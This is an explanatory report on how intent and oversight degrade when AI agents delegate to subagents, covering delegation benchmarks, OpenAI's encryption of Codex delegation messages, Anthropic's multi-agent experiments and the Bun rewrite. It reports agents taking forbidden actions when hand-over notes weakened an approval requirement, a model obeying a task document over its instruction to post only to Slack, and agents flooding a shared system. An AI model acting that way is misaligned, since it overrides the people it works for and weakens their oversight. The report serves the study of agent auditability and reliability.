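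GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything and completed 36 fewer tasks than it did alone, which complicates the earlier finding from Writer's researchers that stronger models delegate better. With subagents available, it failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of those 45 to failures or unchecked results that spread from one agent to the next. In one, a subagent gathering data on teaching assistants' workloads stopped after a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. Other subagents used the summary to create a spreadsheet, a shared page and an email. The team failed after 41 steps on a task that the single agent had completed in 21.

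The main agents in *Lost in Delegation* redid work unnecessarily, but GPT-5.6 Sol's team accepted work without the checks it needed. The benchmark instructed main agents to trust results in the agreed format, which may have contributed.

Kimi K3's gain of 10.2 points isn't all due to delegation either. In 89 of the 130 tasks where its delegation set-up had some advantage in success, steps or cost, the main agent used no subagents. The longer instructions may have led it to a better approach.

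To isolate the effect of planning, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the model plans and told it to follow them. Its match score rose to 92.5%, but on the tasks where it delegated, it still succeeded only about as often as a single agent. The successful runs needed roughly 13% fewer sequential steps but cost about 3.2 times as much.

### A formula for loss along a chain

In both studies most of the trouble arose within one or two hand-overs. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model of what happens over more. Suppose each hand-over keeps the person's intent with probability 1 − *e*. The probability that it survives *k* hand-overs is (1 − *e*)^*k*, so the loss is

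1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*.

With *e* = 0.03, the loss is 14.1% after five hand-overs and 26.3% after ten. Darapaneni and colleagues chose the 3% value to illustrate the model and did not estimate it from real agents.

The formula covers only one path through a tree. In the earlier tree of depth 3 with 155 subagents, a 3% chance of a change at each hand-over means that about five delegation messages would alter the instruction. Because these changes pass down the tree, 12 or 13 subagents on average would work from an altered instruction. The chance that all 155 messages were faithful would be less than 1%.

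Adding more subagents does not cancel out these errors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) explains that subagents in a tree usually do different jobs, so they are not backup copies of one another. If one of them receives the wrong task, no other subagent is doing the right one.

The formula assumes that *e* is the same at every hand-over and that losses are independent. The results for book titles suggest that *e* may not be constant. Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 named a medium, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for newer ones. A chain of agents might therefore pass on a familiar subject almost intact but get a new one wrong at the first step.

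Losses can also come in clusters. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long sequences of dependent calls to software services. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of individual segments. If failures were independent, its success rate over 20 segments would be about 35%, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which did not recheck every earlier segment, but a model that handled the early segments of a job also tended to handle the later ones. An early failure can also make later success less likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for a GPT-4 agent whose code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

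Changes may also tend in a particular direction. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models pass texts along a chain and found that properties such as toxicity and positivity drifted towards particular levels. If every agent in a tree runs on the same model, they may all make the same change, so agreement among them would be poor evidence that the instruction was passed on accurately.

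### When a later agent can restore what was lost

The basic formula also treats every loss as permanent. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a version for a process with a check after each step. If *p* is the chance that a step is right without the check, the chance with it is

*p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

Here *c* is the share of errors the check catches, and *r* is the share of those it repairs. The check can also do harm through false alarms, where *f* is the share of correct steps it wrongly flags and *b* is the share of those that the attempted correction spoils.

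Suppose a check on delegation messages catches 80% of changes and repairs 90% of those it catches, but also wrongly flags 5% of sound messages and spoils a tenth of those. With *p* = 0.97, the loss per hand-over falls from 3% to about 1.3%, and the loss after ten hand-overs falls from 26.3% to 12.5%. These rates are invented, and the check can reach them only if it has the person's original request to compare with the delegation message.

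Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested restoration directly. In one case, a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before anyone can send it outside the company. The note to the next agent describes the missing approval as a formality. That agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the document anyway.

The researchers replayed 64 hand-over notes, most of which left out the requirement, with two executor set-ups. The agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the researchers put back the full requirement, including who could give approval and what to do without approval, forbidden actions fell to zero. They could restore the requirement because someone had kept the complete record.

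These results also suggest that intent can't be measured as a single quantity. The word "approval" stayed in the note, but the rule requiring it was lost. Nor did weakening the requirement more often always lead to more forbidden actions. When the notes went through several rounds of compression, the requirement lost its force in 97.2% of cases, and agents took a forbidden action in 31.9%. Notes that treated the approval as someone else's responsibility weakened the requirement less often, in 76.7% of cases, but led to forbidden actions in 60.8%. Sun and colleagues designed these hand-overs to put pressure on the requirement, so the figures don't estimate how often ordinary delegation goes wrong.

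Averages can mislead in a similar way. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that leading models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 rounds of editing. The damage came from a few severe errors rather than a steady loss of 1.4% per round, which would give the same total. A person who expected gradual loss might check one early round, find nothing wrong and trust the rest.

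A model can also follow a competing instruction over the one it was given when no subagent is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack but followed a task document's instruction to post them publicly.

### Sorting a delegation message line by line

A reviewer can check a delegation message by sorting its contents into what the person asked for, what the agent reasonably inferred, and what the agent invented, then looking for anything in the request that the agent left out. This is more useful than estimating how much of the person's intent survived.

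Here is an invented example. A manager writes: "Find three restaurants in Leeds for our team dinner on 12 March, all with step-free access and under £40 a head." The main agent sends three delegation messages, each after the previous subagent has reported:

1. "Find restaurants in central Leeds that can seat 20 people on the evening of 12 March."
2. "Check each restaurant's own website for step-free access and keep only those that have it."
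3. "Look up the price of three courses with wine at each remaining restaurant. Return the three with the best reviews."

| Message | Part | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restaurants in Leeds on 12 March | Asked | In the request |
| 1 | Evening | Inferred | The request is for a dinner |
| 1 | Central | Invented | The manager named only the city |
| 1 | Seats for 20 | Invented | The manager gave no number |
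| 2 | Step-free access | Asked | In the request |
| 2 | The restaurant's own website | Invented | The manager named no source |
| 3 | Look up the price | Inferred | The limit requires a price |
| 3 | Three courses with wine | Invented | The manager did not specify a meal |
| 3 | Return three | Asked | In the request |
| 3 | Best reviews | Invented | The manager did not mention reviews |
| None | Under £40 a head | Dropped | No subagent receives the limit |

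The categories describe where an instruction came from, not whether it is sensible. Checking a restaurant's own website is probably a good idea, and an agent planning a team dinner does have to guess how many people will come if it can't reach the manager. But if the team has eight people, requiring 20 seats could exclude suitable small restaurants, and the final answer wouldn't mention them.

The missing price limit does more harm. Suppose every subagent does its job perfectly and the third returns three popular restaurants at £55 a head. The main agent still has the manager's request, so it may notice that they are too expensive, but it can't replace them with cheaper ones because the third subagent has already left those out. If message 3 had asked for the prices of all the remaining restaurants, the main agent could have applied the limit itself.

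A reviewer who saw only the three messages would find them clear and reasonable. To notice that the £40 limit had been dropped, the reviewer would have to compare them with the manager's sentence. The same applies further down the tree. If the third subagent delegated part of its work, its message could match the one it had received exactly and still omit the limit.

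## Codex: when the instructions to subagents became unreadable

A reviewer has to be able to read a delegation message to compare it with the original request. In June 2026, OpenAI began encrypting these messages in its coding tool, Codex. By mid-July, people using the company's newest and strongest models in Codex could no longer read them.

Codex keeps a history of each session on the user's machine. The essay *Codex Is Still Open Source* shows a sample entry from before and after the change. The earlier version contains the task a main agent gave to a subagent: "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." The later version has encrypted text in the same place.

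Codex has a program on the user's machine that edits files and runs commands, but its models run on OpenAI's servers. The two communicate through the Responses API. Before June, the API sent each delegation message to the program as ordinary text, and the program stored a copy and used the message to start the subagent. Now the API encrypts the message first. The program stores the ciphertext and sends it back when it starts the subagent, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it for the subagent's model.

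Codex's program is open source, so anyone can inspect or modify it, but it never has the key that decrypts the message to the subagent. OpenAI and the subagent can read that message, but the person whose request led to it can't.

### Versions, models and the off switch

The encryption belongs to the second version of Codex's subagent tools, known as MultiAgentV2. These are the main dates, most of them from Vaughan, in *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*, one of several articles on the dispute from Vaughan's Codex site:

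| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 5 | OpenAI merges the encryption change |
| June 8 | OpenAI releases Codex 0.138.0, the first version to include it |
| June 13 | Ignat Remizov files a bug report asking for a readable record |
| July 4 | Another bug report describes GPT-5.5 ignoring the off switch |
| July 14 | Codex 0.144.4 makes MultiAgentV2 mandatory for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra |

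Also on July 14, OpenAI merged a change that removed the task text from Codex's list of running agents, according to Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*.

Sol and Terra are the two larger GPT-5.6 models. Luna, the smallest, still used the first version of the tools, so its delegation messages remained readable. Accounts of the older GPT-5.5 differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, from mid-July, says OpenAI was apparently moving GPT-5.5 back to readable messages after a period of forced encryption. Vaughan lists it as still encrypted but relies on the July 4 bug report, so The Decoder's account is probably more current.

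The Codex setting that appeared to turn MultiAgentV2 off had no effect with Sol and Terra. This was because OpenAI supplies Codex with a catalogue that specifies which version each model uses, and the catalogue overrides the user's choice. The July 4 report suggested replacing the catalogue entry with a custom one. Vaughan repeats this suggestion but warns that it may stop working if OpenAI retires the first version.

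The Decoder reported that several developers said subagents failed to start under the new system because OpenAI's servers could not decrypt the message, in some cases even when both agents used the same model.

### What the local history still shows

The change covers the initial task one agent sends another, later messages to a running subagent, and follow-up tasks. Most of the rest of the session remains readable.

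| Part of the session | Readable with Sol or Terra? |
|---|---|
| That a subagent started, and when | Yes |
| The short name of its task | Yes |
| The delegation message | No |
| Later messages and follow-up tasks | No |
| The subagent's commands and tool calls | Yes |
| The files it changed | Yes |
| The result it returned | Yes |

A user can therefore reconstruct what a subagent did in some detail. The missing instructions also matter while the subagent is working, because it may need the user's permission for an action. According to OpenAI's June documentation, Codex shows which agent is requesting permission and lets the user open that agent's session before answering. But a request to delete a folder may be sensible for one task and alarming for another, and the user has only the task's short name to judge the request by.

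According to OpenAI's account of running Codex safely, its security staff rely on Codex logs to help explain what the user and the agent intended when software on an employee's machine flags something unusual. An AI system examines the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and the results. If a subagent running on Sol caused the alert, the local log would contain the original request and the subagent's commands, but not the instruction the subagent received.

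### A bad instruction or a bad execution

Suppose a developer asks Codex to replace an old login library everywhere except in the payments code, which another team owns. The main agent gives the job to a subagent. It changes 14 files, three of them in the payments folder, and reports that the work is complete. Here are two delegation messages that could have led to this result:

| | Bad instruction | Bad execution |
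|---|---|---|
| Delegation message | "Replace the old login library in every file that uses it." | "Replace the old login library in every file that uses it, except in the payments folder." |
| Source of the error | The main agent left out the exception | The subagent ignored the exception |
| Suitable repair | Tell the main agent to copy every restriction into its delegation messages | Use a stronger model for the subagent, or have it check its changes against the task |

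When the message is encrypted, the developer has the same evidence in both cases and may choose the wrong fix. A stronger subagent would carry out the first message more thoroughly and might find payments files that the weaker one had missed. Telling the main agent to copy restrictions would not fix the second message, which already contains the exception.

The commands a subagent ran offer some clues about its instruction. A subagent that began by searching the whole codebase may have had a broad instruction, but a careless subagent with a narrow one could do the same. Running the job again wouldn't reveal the original instruction, because the main agent would write a new one and that would be encrypted too. The developer could repeat the job with Luna and read the instruction it writes, but Luna might word the task differently.

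The developer can protect the payments folder without knowing the cause by blocking all agents from writing there. This is sensible, but it works only for restrictions that software can enforce. If the main agent tends to drop restrictions, next time it may drop one that software can't enforce, such as a rule about the wording of customer emails.

Without the delegation messages, even a careful reviewer could blame the wrong agent. In *Lost in Delegation*, GPT-5 mistook a novel for a song, and the researchers could trace the mistake to the main agent because they had those messages. Someone who saw only the user's question and the subagent's work would probably have blamed the subagent.

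Teams also use delegation messages to improve their standing instructions. If a team adds a rule about how to divide work, it can check the messages to see whether the main agent is following it. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that security teams need the messages to find out which subagent received a password or access key from the main agent.

If each delegation message had 150 words, reading all the messages for the earlier tree of 155 subagents would take a little over an hour and a half, a tenth of the time needed to read the reports.

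### OpenAI's silence and other people's explanations

OpenAI gave no reason when it merged the change, and by mid-July it had still not explained it. The explanations in circulation are conjecture.

The most common explanation concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A rival could collect delegation messages from OpenAI's strongest models and use them to train its own model to manage subagents. Developers had reason to think of this because some had recently suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of distilling its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. The exemption for Luna fits this explanation, since a rival would learn less from the smallest model, but it fits a gradual switch to the new tools equally well.

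The Decoder finds privacy just as plausible. OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate material and has the customer's program hold it between requests, so that OpenAI doesn't need to store readable text on its servers. But that explains only why the message is on the user's machine, not why it is encrypted. Codex also kept the message there before June, as ordinary text, and still keeps the user's own requests there in readable form. *Codex Is Still Open Source* mentions a third possibility, that OpenAI wants to check that nobody has altered the messages on the way. A digital signature could do this without hiding the text.

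Of the three explanations, only the one about rivals requires that users be unable to read the messages. That makes it the most likely, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

Codex had never been fully open to inspection. In 2025 the AI Agent Index, a university catalogue of agent products, listed Codex's record of actions as visible, though summarized. OpenAI was already encrypting the reasoning a model produces before its answer, a practice it documented in May 2025. When a long session nears the model's context limit, OpenAI's servers also condense the older part into an encrypted block, which the Codex program stores and sends back but cannot read.

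*Codex Is Still Open Source* distinguishes these practices from the June change because reasoning helps one model reach an answer, while a delegation message directs another agent to act. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since a single agent can also delete a file because of something in its hidden reasoning. But the reviewer can still read the instruction that agent received and judge whether it obeyed, whereas the encryption hides the instruction a subagent receives.

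### The request for a readable copy

Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, filed the bug report that became the centre of the dispute. In *Regression*, which he posted as ignatremizov, he traced the loss to the June 5 change and called it a regression, a programmer's term for an update that breaks something that used to work.

Remizov proposed that Codex keep sending the subagent its task as ciphertext but also store a readable copy in the local history. He wrote a modified version of Codex to demonstrate the idea, with three settings: encrypted only, encrypted with a readable copy, and plain text. His version rejects any message whose readable copy is empty and limits each message to 8 KiB, or about 1,300 words of English at most.

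This would give users most of what they had lost, but they couldn't be sure the readable copy was accurate. As Vaughan describes the design, the main agent supplies both the encrypted message and the copy. The program can check that the copy isn't empty, but it can't check that the two match, because it has no key. A model asked to write the same task twice might shorten the second version or leave out a condition. In the login example, the copy might include the payments exception even if the encrypted message didn't. OpenAI could avoid this by having its servers make the copy from the original text just before encrypting it. A modified version of the local program couldn't do this.

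Whether the proposal would satisfy OpenAI depends on why the company encrypts the messages. If it does so for privacy or to prevent tampering, it would lose almost nothing by allowing a readable copy on the user's own machine. If it wants to prevent distillation, the copy would defeat that purpose, because a rival could buy a subscription and collect the logs.

OpenAI could compromise by giving readable copies only to organisations it has vetted. It already provides Codex activity logs to business and education customers through its Compliance Platform. According to Vaughan, it has not disclosed whether those logs include readable delegation messages, so a company with record-keeping duties would need to ask. This compromise would not help individual developers, who do much of the debugging.

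In OpenAI's only reported reply, a contributor from the company declined the request and said that the protocol "remains under development", according to press coverage that Vaughan (2026) cites. The bug report was still open on July 27, and Vaughan counted 27 interactions on it but no official response.

OpenAI has not announced a reversal or adopted Remizov's optional copy. In late November, its documentation for Multi-agent, the related feature for software developers, still described the messages between agents as encrypted. Developers can see which agent sent a message and which received it, but not the text. The feature works with all the GPT-5.6 models and with newer ones up to GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI mentions no exceptions to the encryption.

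This suggests that OpenAI has kept the practice and extended it to newer models, but it doesn't prove that every current version of Codex does the same, because Multi-agent and Codex are separate products. Codex users can check their own version by giving a subagent a harmless task and looking for the task's text in the local history.

### Ways around it, and what Claude Code shows

Some proposed workarounds cannot recover the message. Vaughan recommends having Codex ask for approval before it starts a subagent, because he says the approval prompt contains the text before encryption. But by his own account, the text is already encrypted when it reaches the user's machine. For the same reason, a script that runs just before each subagent starts can log the time and the short task name, but the message will be ciphertext.

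A team can also tell the main agent to write a summary of each task to a file before delegating it. But the agent may skip this step, and a one-line summary could omit an important detail. Asking a subagent afterwards what it was told has a similar drawback, because the team has no original to check the answer against.

Using Luna does preserve the actual message, but Luna is a weaker model. Another option is to run separate Codex sessions from a script. In Vaughan's example, one session analyses the code and saves its recommendation to a file, which the script uses to write the prompt for a second session. Because the second session receives an ordinary user prompt, its exact instructions stay readable, even with Sol. But the team has to build and maintain the coordination itself, including deciding when to start each session and how to combine the results.

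Anthropic's Claude Code, a direct competitor, leaves delegation messages readable, according to a guide from the software company Tembo that Vaughan cites. The guide describes a setting that prints each delegation as it happens, with the subagent's role and task text. Users can also have Claude Code run a script whenever a subagent finishes, for example to save a record. Vaughan's account is second-hand, but the full transcripts returned by Garg's status checks support part of it. Users may have to search these long transcripts for an instruction, but they can still read it.

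## Anthropic's group experiments: more agents, more unfinished work

Even a reviewer who can read every delegation message may not know whether the agents' work fits together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents sharing a project. Groups running older models proposed hundreds of changes that never became part of the project.

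Anthropic's researchers started all of these agents themselves, so no main agent decided how many others to create. The results are therefore evidence about how much a group produces and how well it coordinates, but they don't measure spawning.

### Eighty agents build a game

Each group had 12 hours to build a text-based open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Groups ranged from 10 to 80 agents. Anthropic tested five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

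The researchers also tried three prompts. In the simplest, they told the agents to form teams and work together. In another, they specified which kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the last, they made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and every game was poor. The games didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn.

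The models differed much more in how they handled pull requests:

| Model | Pull requests in groups of 80 | Use of shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Opened 876, closed few | Agents changed the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.6 | Opened 980, closed few | Agents changed the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 | Merged most | Agents mostly kept to their own files |
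| Mythos Preview | Merged most | Agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Merged most | Agents shared files more than with the other newer models |

The Opus 4.6 group opened a pull request every 44 seconds on average. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 82 hours to review all 980.

Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A group that merges a smaller share can still finish more work. Suppose 10 agents merge 90 of their 100 pull requests, while 80 agents merge 180 of their 900. The larger group has finished twice as much, but it has also left 720 pull requests unmerged instead of 10. Someone has to sort through those or decide to throw them away.

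Part of the difficulty is that the number of possible collisions grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 80 form 3,160. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested up to 32 agents rewriting the same file at once. The number of conflicts was always one less than the number of agents. Warning the agents about conflicts did not help, because the warnings came after the edits. Scheduling the work in advance prevented every conflict.

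Such overlaps are also common outside experiments. According to *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 79.4% of agents' pull requests in a large collection from GitHub, a website for shared code, were open at the same time as others. The researchers tried merging 747 overlapping pairs, and 19.8% of the pairs from the same agent product had text conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating rates from this sample as estimates for all of GitHub, because the researchers deliberately included extra pairs from different products.

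Agents that don't conflict can also waste work by doing the same job twice. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested his own tool, which lets agents claim tasks in a shared log. The share of work that only repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero. Appointing a leader may help in some settings, although Anthropic's chief-executive prompt did little to improve the game. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents working for different users shared a budget.

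### What a high merged share can hide

The merged share is the number of pull requests merged by the end of the run, divided by the number opened. Agents can raise it most easily by staying out of each other's files. If each of 80 agents writes its own inventory system in its own folder, nothing conflicts and every pull request can merge, but the game ends up with 80 inventory systems. A group that builds one system together will have more conflicts and a lower merged share, but may produce a better game.

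Anthropic therefore also measured code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers took the proportion that other agents had written. They then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent itself had written a larger share. If *s* is the agent's share of a file, its score is

Σ *s*(1 − *s*) / Σ *s*,

where each sum runs over all its files. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of the combat file and 5% of the map file. Other agents wrote 10% of one and 95% of the other, which gives a simple average of 52.5%. The weighted score is only about 14%, because the agent's small edit to the map counts for little.

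A score of zero means the agent touched no file that others had worked on, and a score near one means it mostly made small contributions to other agents' files. The score measures how much agents' work overlapped but not how useful the overlap was, so an agent that only corrected spelling in others' files would score very high.

Anthropic reported the score of the median agent in each group. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, that agent had written nearly all the code in its files, so these models had avoided conflicts largely by working separately. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merged share with relatively high code sharing, but its sharing was still low in absolute terms, and its games were still poor.

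In most companies, a colleague reads a change before accepting it. Anthropic mentions no human reviewers in the game experiment, so a merged pull request meant only that the change had entered the shared code.

### Goals that software can check

Other large groups have finished difficult projects. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler could compile Linux, the core of a widely used operating system. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced a formal (computer-checkable) proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

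The agents on the proof ran a newer model, which probably explains some of the difference. But these projects also had goals that software could check. A test can show whether a compiler compiles Linux, and a proof checker rejects a proof with a missing step, but no comparable program can detect that a game built by 80 agents is confusing.

Anthropic has also tested agents that do spawn others. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 166 tasks in which agents had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and hidden tests checked whether the copy behaved like the original. Anthropic compared a single agent, a fixed team of five, and a main agent that could spawn any number of subagents. The team of five reached a score of 60% in half the single agent's time. The main agent with subagents had a smaller speedup but the highest final score, even though its subagents saw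 only the instructions it wrote for them. Both multi-agent setups used more tokens than the single agent to reach a given score.

These results show that spawning subagents can improve a product when there is a good test for it. They don't show how much of the subagents' work the main agent discarded, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of work merged in the game experiment.

### A loosely worded search for flaws

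In another experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent, the arbiter, decided whether each submission was new and valid.

Anthropic compared this group with agents that worked separately, each searching a part of the code that the researchers had chosen. With Mythos Preview, the results were:

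| | Group of 45 | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the 15 projects | Assigned parts of the core directories |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparably efficient when counting only flaws in the core directories, the folders with each project's main code, where the separate agents had been told to look. The group used about 203,000 tokens per flaw in those directories. This comparison is imperfect, because the group's 27 million tokens include those it used in other folders. If all 266 flaws it found are counted, the group seems to have been three times as efficient, but about half of those flaws were outside the core directories.

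The group could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, while the separate agents had to search the places they were given. The experiment therefore changed both where the agents could search and whether they worked together, and we can't tell from the totals how much each change mattered. A fairer test would give both sets of agents the same directories, or let both search everywhere.

The wording matters just as much to someone who wants to use the results. A company that asks for "flaws in this project" may get many reports about example programs or test tools that its customers never run. Every report could be correct and still take time to check. If the company cares only about the code that handles payments, it needs to say so in the instruction.

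The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found. A small overlap suggests that both methods missed many more. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) estimates the minimum number that both missed by multiplying the number only one search found by the number only the other found, then dividing by the number both found. In the core directories, that is roughly 121 × 9 ÷ 12, or about 91 flaws.

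The estimate assumes that a flaw found by one method is at least as likely as other flaws to be found by the other method. That may be wrong here, because agents in the group specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and the separate agents may have been better at finding different kinds. The estimate also assumes that all the accepted flaws were real. Anthropic left the arbiter to decide which were real, and did not report how many submissions the arbiter rejected.

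### Why copies make the same choices

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, and called it "mvp-game-loop", although nobody had suggested the name.

Anthropic saw similar behaviour elsewhere. When agents wrote short fiction with no guidance on the subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group was free to build anything impressive, more than half of the agents chose a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

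Two agents given the same task differ only in their model, their context and the software around them, whereas two people bring different training, habits and memories to it. Agents that share all three tend to make the same choice, even when thousands are possible. Agents from different companies, working on different jobs, should vary more.

Agents that all make the same choice can overwhelm a shared resource. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500.

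### Agreement among copies

The same similarity makes agreement between agents weak evidence that they are right. Suppose a main agent sends one question to three subagents, each of which is wrong 10% of the time, and all three give the same answer. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on only one question in a thousand. If they share every mistake, all three will be wrong on one question in ten, so the second and third answers add no evidence.

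Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. They had three copies of a model watch a teammate and infer something about it, such as which kind of task it wanted:

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

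Opus 5.5 made far fewer mistakes than GPT-5.4-mini, but when one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five, compared with half the time for GPT-5.4-mini. A better model's answers are therefore more reliable, but agreement among its copies is less informative about whether an answer is right.

Adding more copies does little to help. If the errors of any two answers have correlation *r*, then *n* answers are worth

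*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between answers from the same small model to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Thirty answers were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. A thousand would be worth no more, because the value can never exceed 1/*r*. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so mixing models helps somewhat, but even then the limit is about 1.7.

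Voting works better for some kinds of programming. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 versions of one program, all written by coding agents, on a million test cases each. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The 48 versions came from a mix of models, agent products and programming languages. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) took all its versions from one model, and voting delivered less than 30% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

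Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Subagents that receive the same delegation message have the same problem. In the restaurant example, the £40 limit was missing from the message, so ten subagents could agree on a restaurant that costs £55, even if each ran on a different model.

Agents with different information can also agree on the wrong answer. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, who discussed it and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than choosing at random, because their discussions centred on what everyone already knew. A single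 agent with all the facts was almost always right.

A reviewer who learns that several subagents agreed should ask whether they ran on the same model, received the same message or read one another's answers. The reviewer can get evidence that doesn't depend on the agents' opinions by running the code, opening the cited source or comparing the result with the person's original request.

These checks cover only what the agents pass on. If agents screen 1,000 documents and pass 200 to a lawyer, the lawyer can find mistakes among the 200 but learns nothing about relevant documents among the other 800. Chang and Zhang calculate that checking a random 192 of those 800 would let the lawyer estimate the number of missed documents to within 50, with 95% confidence. The sample would need to be the same size whether three agents or 300 did the screening.

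## The Bun rewrite: reviewing a million lines written by agents

Unlike the games that Anthropic's groups of agents built, Bun is a tool that many people rely on to run JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had up to 64 Claude agents at a time translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The pull request added about 1,009,000 lines, and Sumner merged it although no person had read all of it.

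*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account, but Sumner has a stake in how the rewrite is seen. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, runs its own coding tool on it, and sells Claude Fable 5, the model that did the translating. He used the model before its release. The code and its history are public, though, so outsiders can check many of the numbers.

Sumner wanted the change because Bun kept having memory bugs. In Zig, programmers must release each piece of memory themselves once the program is done with it. If they forget, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory. If they release it too early, or twice, the program may crash. Rust does most of this cleanup automatically, and its compiler catches many of these mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to make the switch by hand, with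 no time for other improvements, and he thought the team would never have done it.

### From a written guide to a merge

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the guide was about 600 lines long. Agents then drafted a second document on how long each item in the program's data structures should stay in memory. Other agents reviewed both documents, and Sumner read them over. He had decided that the Rust code should follow the Zig code closely, file by file, and that improvements would wait.

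All the translating agents therefore worked from the same rules, which a person had read. In this way the job was more like the Codex spreadsheet feature, which creates a thousand tasks from one template, than a tree of agents in which each writes new instructions for the next.

The trial run covered three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others checked it against the original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. In its advice on such migrations, Anthropic (2026) describes a further test at this stage. One agent translated three files by the rules, another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third used the differences to write new rules. The test exposed two serious problems that agents would otherwise have repeated across the codebase.

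The rest of the work followed the same pattern of one author, two reviewers and a fixer. Each reviewer had its own context, received the change without the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner calls this adversarial review. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library but released it before the library had finished with it. The library would have used the released memory and then released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the fault.

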